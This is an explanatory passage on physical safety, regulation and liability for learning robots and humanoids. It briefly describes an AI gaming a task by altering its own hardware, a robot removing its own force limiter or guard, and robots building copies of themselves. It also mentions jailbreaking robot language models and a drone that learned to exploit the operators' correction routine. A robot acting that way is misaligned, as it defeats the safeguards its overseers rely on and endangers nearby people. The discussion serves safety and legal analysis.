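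In practice the robots are far from this, as the 625 failures show. But an inspector judging by a humanoid's body alone could rule out only a few tasks, mainly those that need more strength, speed or reach than it has. Making the robot small and weak rules out more tasks but makes it less useful. EngineAI is instead making its humanoids more capable, with a controller that keeps them steady while they carry more than 35 kg.

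Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* notes that no single robot fits every task. A wheeled machine does well indoors, while a humanoid may be better on uneven ground. The difference between these bodies also matters for safety.

### Switching off a robot that balances

An industrial arm is bolted to the floor, and an emergency button can stop it in place by cutting its power and clamping its joints. A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly shifting its weight and moving its feet, so the same button makes it fall.

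The Agile ONE SN gives an idea of the danger. Suppose that it falls stiffly, like a pole with its weight spread evenly. Its head then reaches the floor at

√(3 × g × height) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.4) ≈ 6.4 m/s

The fall releases the energy that the robot's weight gains on the way down:

40 kg × 9.8 × 0.7 m ≈ 270 J

That is about 170 times the energy of the DLR arm moving at its limit for a free hand. If the pole starts five degrees from vertical, it lands in about 1.1 seconds. A real robot would probably crumple somewhat, especially with the easily turned joints that Agility Robotics recommends, but its 40 kg would still land on whatever was below, such as a toddler or a dog.

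A designer could have the robot crouch or lie down before the power goes off. But crouching takes working motors, sensors and balance software, and a fault in one of these may be why somebody pressed the stop button. A second, much simpler controller with its own battery could control the crouch, and engineers could test it far more thoroughly than a learned model. The crouch would still fail if a leg motor had broken. Lying down can also be the wrong response, for instance when the robot is halfway up a staircase with a person below.

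A two-armed robot on a heavy, wide wheeled base avoids the problem because it stays standing with the power off. Agility Robotics prefers legs because a wide base does not fit into narrow hallways and a robot that is pushed can step to a new position faster than wheels can roll there. Both reasons apply to crowded workplaces. In a flat without stairs, the wheeled robot seems safer.

Safety standards do not yet adequately cover balancing robots. Agility Robotics expects these robots to move from the back rooms of shops into public spaces only gradually, as makers learn to certify them as safe. It expects them to reach family homes last, after years of safe operation elsewhere. The company refers to a 2025 study by a group at the IEEE, an association of engineers, which sets out a path towards safety standards for humanoids.

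Stopping many robots at once is even harder. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory to test robot safety, point out that if a fleet's software turns out to be dangerous, somebody may have to visit every warehouse, hospital and home with one of the robots. The maker could instead keep every robot permanently connected and stop them all remotely, but that connection gives intruders a way in, as it did with DJI's vacuum cleaners.

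### Robots that could alter their own bodies

Alt and colleagues also argue that a capable robot could modify its own hardware. It might remove a guard, or alter a part to score well on a task without doing it. In the extreme case, robots would build and repair other robots, including copies of themselves. Alt and colleagues are writing about future machines and do not describe a robot that has done any of this.

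The earlier examples assumed that a machine could not alter its own hardware limits. The Therac-20's protective circuits worked regardless of what the software commanded, partly because the software had no way to physically alter them. A humanoid that can use a screwdriver could in principle open the panel covering its own force limiter, or the one on another robot. It could do this without any wish to escape control, since an owner tired of false alarms might ask it to.

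In x′ = f(x, u, e), wear and damage change the dynamics f from outside, but a robot that modified itself would change f through its own commands u. It would still have a reachable set, but to compute it, an engineer would have to consider every part within the robot's reach that it could attach or remove. Gordon Pask's dish of iron threads was a small, early example of a device whose body changed.

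A software limit or removable clutch on a strong motor offers little protection against a robot with tools, because removing the limit or clutch restores the motor's full strength. To become stronger, a robot with a weak motor would have to find a stronger one, fit it and get the controller to work with it, which is well beyond any robot in the tests above. A manufacturer worried about tampering therefore has a reason to build weak robots rather than strong ones with restraints.

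### Risks beyond collisions

Alt and colleagues think that safety engineers are concentrating on too narrow a danger. They write that existing standards deal with harm on impact, and that one result is that most robots whose work involves contact still need a fence or something similar. But a robot can cause harm without hitting anyone, for example by handing a knife to a toddler or by accidentally making and releasing a poisonous compound in a laboratory. Robots will also need to notice when an ordinary action has become dangerous. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) found in *EnvTrap* that models often continue with an action after a change in the layout has made it hazardous.

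Perlo and colleagues sort the risks into physical, informational, economic and social ones. Their physical risks include jailbreaking, in which people talk a robot's language model out of its safety rules. Researchers have already done this to commercial robots. The other categories include mobile surveillance, the loss of manual jobs, the concentration of wealth among robot owners, and confusion about who is liable for an injury. Alt and colleagues also warn of a gradual change that may be very hard to reverse, in which people redesign buildings and cities around machines, as they once did around cars.

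Friedrich and Agility Robotics take a different view of what comes next. Agility Robotics calls AI "software trapped behind the physics of the hardware it's running on" and rejects forecasts that robot bodies will become a cheap commodity. If that is right, better models alone won't produce the capable robots that Alt and colleagues worry about, and society has more time to prepare. Friedrich and Agility Robotics gain if customers believe that hardware is the scarce part, and Alt and colleagues gain if funders believe that robot safety is neglected, so both arguments have to be judged on the evidence.

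A fairly direct way to test whether the body or the model limits a robot is to have a skilled person operate it. The problem is probably the body or the controls if the person fails too, and the model if the person succeeds where it failed. People operating the G1 humanoid could do all five tasks, so by this test the model was the tighter limit. The result is less clear for the laundry-folding arms, where the model did as well as the operators did on their first try. More practice might improve both, or the heavy arms and imprecise grippers might hold both back. Agility Robotics' position would gain support if the best operators kept failing at tasks such as screwing in a bulb, and if newer models stopped doing better with the same hands.

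By contrast, Dyna Robotics (2026) reports large gains from software on unchanged robots. It says that success in precise manufacturing tasks rose from 20% to between 80% and 90% when it pretrained its model on far more video of people, with no change to the later training on robots. The company expects the gains to continue as it adds video. Research papers from the same months are more cautious. *Zero-WAM* (2026) finds that making vision-language-action models larger has not closed the gap on tasks they never trained on, and *MotorMind* holds that the range of their robot data still limits them. Both papers attribute these limits to the models and their data, so neither supports the hardware argument.

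Much of what Perlo and colleagues fear doesn't depend on skilful hands. A clumsy robot with a camera can film a bedroom, and a jailbroken one can walk into somebody. A hardware bottleneck would delay these risks only by slowing the spread of robots into homes, so sales figures would be better evidence than dexterity tests. Robots that build copies of themselves, by contrast, would need nearly everything that Agility Robotics says is missing, and the first sign to look for is a robot that repairs another without human help.

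## European law on machines that learn

In the European Union, manufacturers will soon have a legal duty to keep learning machines within limits, whether or not the machines' bodies do so. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Under it, the control system of a machine with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" must not make the machine perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

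The preamble to the European Union's Regulation describes newer machines that work on defined tasks in structured environments, yet can learn new actions there. This is close to what Johnson and Verdicchio predicted of a learning Roomba, which would find new ways of cleaning but stay on the floor. A Roomba's body already keeps it from flying, so no law has to. The rule that a machine must keep to its task and space matters only where its parts would let it leave them, and there the manufacturer has to supply the limit.

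### What a manufacturer must do and show

The rule is in Annex III, the Regulation's list of safety requirements. A manufacturer starts with a risk assessment, in which it defines the machine's limits, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, then identifies the hazards and estimates how likely and how severe the injuries could be. It must remove hazards through the design where possible, then use guards and protective devices, and finally warn the user.

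For a learning machine, the assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which leaves out anything the machine learns that nobody intended or foresaw. The rule on task and space makes no such exception, so a manufacturer can't defend itself by saying it didn't expect the machine to learn to leave its space. But like the other requirements, the rule applies only under conditions that the manufacturer foresees and in foreseeable abnormal situations.

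A machine must be built so that, while it is learning, neither it nor its operators can change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. People must be able to correct it at any time. Where relevant, it must also tell its operators what it is about to do and why. This makes its actions more predictable, so a robot that announces "turning left" is easier to work beside, even if nobody could have guessed a minute earlier that it would turn.

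Software that performs safety functions must record data about its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. A log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software must cover five years. Authorities can demand the source code or programming logic if they need it to check the machine. The Regulation defines source code as something people can understand, and people can hardly understand the numbers in a trained neural network. The manufacturer would therefore have to rely mainly on tests and on limits outside the network to show that the robot stays within its task.

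Manufacturers assess most machines themselves and then attach the CE mark. But the Regulation requires an independent body to assess learning systems that perform safety functions, such as a network that processes camera images and stops a robot arm when a person comes near. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), this assessment covers only the embedded learning system, not the whole machine.

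If a neural network moves a robot's arms and a simple conventional circuit stops them near people, the network performs no safety function, so this rule requires no outside assessment of it. That gives manufacturers a good reason to keep safety functions out of learned software, a practice that the example of the Therac-20's interlocks also supports. But the rule leaves the manufacturer to judge whether the network keeps to its task.

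The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the Regulation has no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving", so it isn't clear which machines count. The preamble exempts software from outside assessment if it cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions. But a manufacturer might train a robot's network once, freeze it and sell thousands of copies. That network no longer learns, but nobody programmed its functions. If such networks don't count as self-evolving, the rule on task and space would miss many robots whose behaviour came entirely from training.

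### The date, and what changed in 2026

In September 2025, industry groups published a *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions*, arguing that people might interpret and apply the new requirements differently. IBF Solutions, which sells software for certifying machines, lists the rule for self-evolving control systems among the provisions the groups wanted to delay.

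The Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which takes machinery out of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendments to the Regulation, and none of them changes its starting date. A paper for a committee of the Northern Ireland Assembly, which examined the change because the Regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, gives the same date. Shops may keep selling machines that lawfully reached the market before that date.

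Manufacturers therefore have to obey the rule on task and space before the guidance on how to do so is finished. Experts endorsed four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026, but the editors had not yet agreed on the one about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Technical standards are also late. If a manufacturer follows an officially recognised standard, its machine is presumed to comply. Without one, the manufacturer must justify its own solution, and Innovation Post's *La sicurezza non si improvvisa* stresses that the missing standards don't excuse anyone from the requirements. The shortage is worst for humanoids. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that, according to a guide written for Robot Magazine, none of five planned ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged robots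 had been published.

### A fenced arm, a floor cleaner and a humanoid

An industrial arm bolted to the floor inside a fence can meet the rule on movement space through its hardware. Its reach is limited, mechanical stops can reduce it further, and an interlock can stop the arm when somebody opens the gate. The manufacturer can then let a network learn any movement inside the fence, because no command could move the arm outside it.

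The parts an arm handles are harder to contain than the arm itself. A part that leaves the gripper at 5 m/s and an upward angle of 45 degrees travels about 2.5 m before falling back to the height it left. If an arm learned to toss parts into a bin because tossing is quicker than placing, the parts might leave its movement space even though the arm stayed inside. Annex III separately forbids machines to drop or eject what they hold. The manufacturer could prevent tossing in the conventional program that passes commands to the motors, by letting the gripper open only when the arm is moving slowly. A solid fence that is tall enough would still stop the part if that program failed.

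The rule probably does not cover the Roomba, the example that began the argument. The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under European law on electrical or radio equipment, and the preamble gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. A robot lawnmower is apparently covered. Heute's *Mähroboter* explains that a mower that learns must never leave its working area, for example by moving onto the pavement.

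A cleaning robot in a supermarket would also be covered. Annex III requires such a machine to work in an enclosed zone, to carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or to do both if the risk assessment calls for it. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop it remotely, and it must not run while the supervisory function is off.

The manufacturer could store the cleaner's movement space as a map, but a row of posts in front of an escalator would keep the cleaner off even if the software misjudged the cleaner's position. A sensor under the cleaner that cut power to the wheels at an edge would also do this, provided the cleaner moved slowly enough to stop in time. Keeping the cleaner to its task is easier, since it has little besides brushes and wheels. The rule would not stop it from filming customers, because it could do that while cleaning where it should.

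A humanoid is the hardest of these machines to make comply with the rule. Walls and locked doors can confine its movement, but inside them it can reach whatever a person can. Annex III also requires that an emergency stop create no additional risks and that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that falls over when it loses power has trouble meeting either requirement. The manufacturer could program the robot to crouch, since the Regulation allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements. It could also rely on a provision that a machine's design must come as close as possible to any objective that the state of the art does not allow it to meet. A regulator might answer that a robot on a wide wheeled base already meets the objective.

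The manufacturer then has to define the humanoid's task. If it writes "housework", the rule excludes almost nothing, but the risk assessment must cover knives, boiling water, bleach and all the other hazards of housework. If it writes "moving closed boxes of up to 10 kg between two shelves", the assessment is short, but the manufacturer must ensure that the robot does nothing else. A conventional program can limit the robot's speed, force and position, but those limits can't distinguish putting a box down on the shelf from putting it down on somebody's foot, since the movements may be nearly the same.

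The manufacturer could replace the hands with flat paddles that can hold a box but not a knife. That would satisfy the rule fairly well by turning the humanoid into a dedicated machine, but the customer would lose the versatility they paid for. A customer who later retrained the robot for other work might have to take over the manufacturer's legal duties if the manufacturer did not foresee the change and it made the robot more dangerous and called for new protective measures.

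Training alone is a poor way to keep a machine in its space. In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), the law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey describe engineers who were teaching a drone to stay inside a circle and fly towards its centre. The drone improved for a while, then began to leave the circle whenever it got near the edge. The engineers eventually traced this to the training data. Each time the drone had strayed, someone had switched it off and carried it back inside, so in the data, flying out was a quick way to get back to the middle.

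The drone's propellers had always been able to take it outside, but a net would have kept it in, however it was trained. The engineers' habit of carrying the drone back might even have seemed like good practice under the Machinery Regulation, which requires that people always be able to correct a learning machine. But the drone learned from being carried back, so the correction encouraged it to keep flying outside.

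### The responsibility gap

Safety rules apply before an accident, and liability law decides who pays afterwards. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would create cases where nobody could fairly be held responsible. On his account, a person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, including the ability to predict its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine has this control and passes it to the operator along with the instructions. If a machine keeps learning after it is sold, its behaviour comes to depend on experiences the maker never saw and rules the operator can't read.

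Matthias illustrates this with several machines. A robot dog learns that it can move faster by galloping, and runs into a child. Signals take too long for anyone on Earth to steer a rover on another planet, so the rover learns for itself which ground it can cross, and it falls into a crevice. A lift that has learned to schedule its own stops leaves an executive waiting on a high floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting about an important contract. Matthias thinks that society must either give up such machines or accept that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

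Bertolini replies in *Robots as Products* (2013) that people can list a robot's possible actions in advance, and that a robot is free to learn only because its producer gave it that freedom. He concludes that robots are products and that the law should treat their makers as it treats the makers of other products. Johnson and Verdicchio, who argue that a robot's unpredictability has limits, reach a similar conclusion because people chose the machine's sensors and actuators and decided to release it.

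The point about the producer's choice seems right. A person can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out, like a driver who sets off with bad brakes. Matthias could answer that a maker that tests its robot carefully has done nothing like that. But careful testing shows only that the maker was not careless. The maker still decided that the benefits of a machine that keeps learning were worth some accidents, and it earned money from that decision.

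The robot dog also supports Bertolini's argument better than Matthias's. The maker could not predict the gallop, but it could measure the motors and calculate the highest speed that any gait could reach. A 2 kg dog running at 1 m/s has about 1 joule of kinetic energy, as much as a half-litre bottle of water falling 20 cm. If that was too much for a small child, weaker motors or a soft nose would have made every gait safer, including those nobody had thought of.

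### Foreseeing an act and foreseeing a harm

The list of actions works less well for the lift. A lift goes up, goes down, stops and opens its doors, so its list is about as complete as possible. But the executive missed his meeting because the lift was somewhere else, and studying its motors would not reveal the consequences for him. In x′ = f(x, u, e), the list covers the commands u, while the harm also depends on the surroundings e. The harm from the Cruise car's pullover in San Francisco also depended on its surroundings.

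Two American lawyers doubted that existing law was adequate for robots that learn. The judge Curtis Karnow, writing in the book *Robot Law* (2016), expected the traditional theories of negligence and strict liability to fail for truly autonomous robots, because both depend on what somebody could have foreseen. A robot that learns by physically acting on the world and registering the results develops behaviour that was not in its original program. Calo, in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), thinks the difficulty arises because robots combine embodiment with what he calls emergence, useful behaviour that nobody specified. Software has behaved unexpectedly for decades, but a robot that does so can injure people. His example of a hybrid car in a closed garage shows how there could be victims without anyone obviously at fault.

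Courts have long dealt with surprising accidents, however, and they don't usually require that anyone foresaw the exact course of events. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. Two boys went to explore, a lamp fell in, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

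By contrast, the Court of Appeal in England held in Doughty v Turner Manufacturing (1964) that an employer did not have to pay a worker burned when a vat of extremely hot liquid erupted. Somebody had knocked a cover into the vat. Everyone knew that a splash could burn people, but nobody knew that the heat would change the cover chemically and make the liquid erupt a minute or two later.

These courts asked whether the kind of harm was foreseeable and did not need a list of acts. The family in the garage would therefore have a strong case, since carmakers have long known that exhaust fumes kill people in closed garages, even though the car's reason for starting the engine was new. The child whom the robot dog knocked over would have a strong case too. This test, rather than Bertolini's list of actions, makes the responsibility gap smaller than Matthias feared. A manufacturer can know every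 movement its robot could make and still face an accident like the eruption in the vat. For instance, a kitchen robot might wipe a worktop with two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. A court might well call that harm foreseeable if the danger of mixing the products was printed on the bottles, but probably not if no chemist had known about the reaction.

The result also depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Some injury is foreseeable with almost any machine, but a harm described as specifically as "a boy suffers burns from an exploding lamp in a manhole" is foreseeable with almost none. Each side's lawyers will choose the description that helps their case.

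The likelihood of the harm also matters, because nobody has to guard against every remote possibility. The engineers in Lemley and Casey's example knew that the drone could leave the circle and had a routine for when it did, but they had not foreseen that the routine would make it leave more often. If the drone had hit a passer-by, the kind of act and the kind of harm would both have been foreseeable, but an estimate of the risk based on its early flights would have been far too low. A manufacturer who relies on such an estimate for a machine that learns has to keep checking it.

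### Liability without fault

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove the damage, a defect, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

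In judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after the sale. The Directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This is essentially Bertolini's point about the freedom to learn, and it means that arguing that the robot taught itself is a weak defence.

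Under these rules, the child in Matthias's examples could claim for the injury. The executive could not claim for the lost contract, because the Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not lost business alone. The rover's owner could not claim for the rover either, because the Directive excludes damage to the defective product itself. Claims over the lift and the rover would depend on contracts or national law.

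Under the older rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went on sale. This defence might have excused nearly every defect that a learning machine acquired later. The new Directive removes the defence where the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that is still under the manufacturer's control. Claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, but according to the preamble, continued learning can change a product so substantially that it counts as new and the ten years start again.

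The Directive also gives the Machinery Regulation's rule on task and space more force. If a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, a court must presume that the product is defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Someone injured by a supermarket cleaning robot that had left its defined space could use this presumption without having to explain why the neural network steered it there. The Regulation probably doesn't cover Roombas, in which case someone who tripped over one could not rely on its rule. A person hurt by a humanoid doing the "housework" its maker had defined as its task could not use the presumption either, unless the robot had broken some other mandatory safety requirement.

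One remaining defence suits the makers of learning machines. A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The defence depends on the general state of knowledge, so it does not protect a company that simply failed to look. But a company whose robot had learned something dangerous might argue that no existing method could have detected it in the robot's neural network. The claimant could reply that it was possible to discover that the robot was strong enough to break an arm without examining the network. The outcome may vary by country, because the Directive lets member states exclude this defence under certain conditions.
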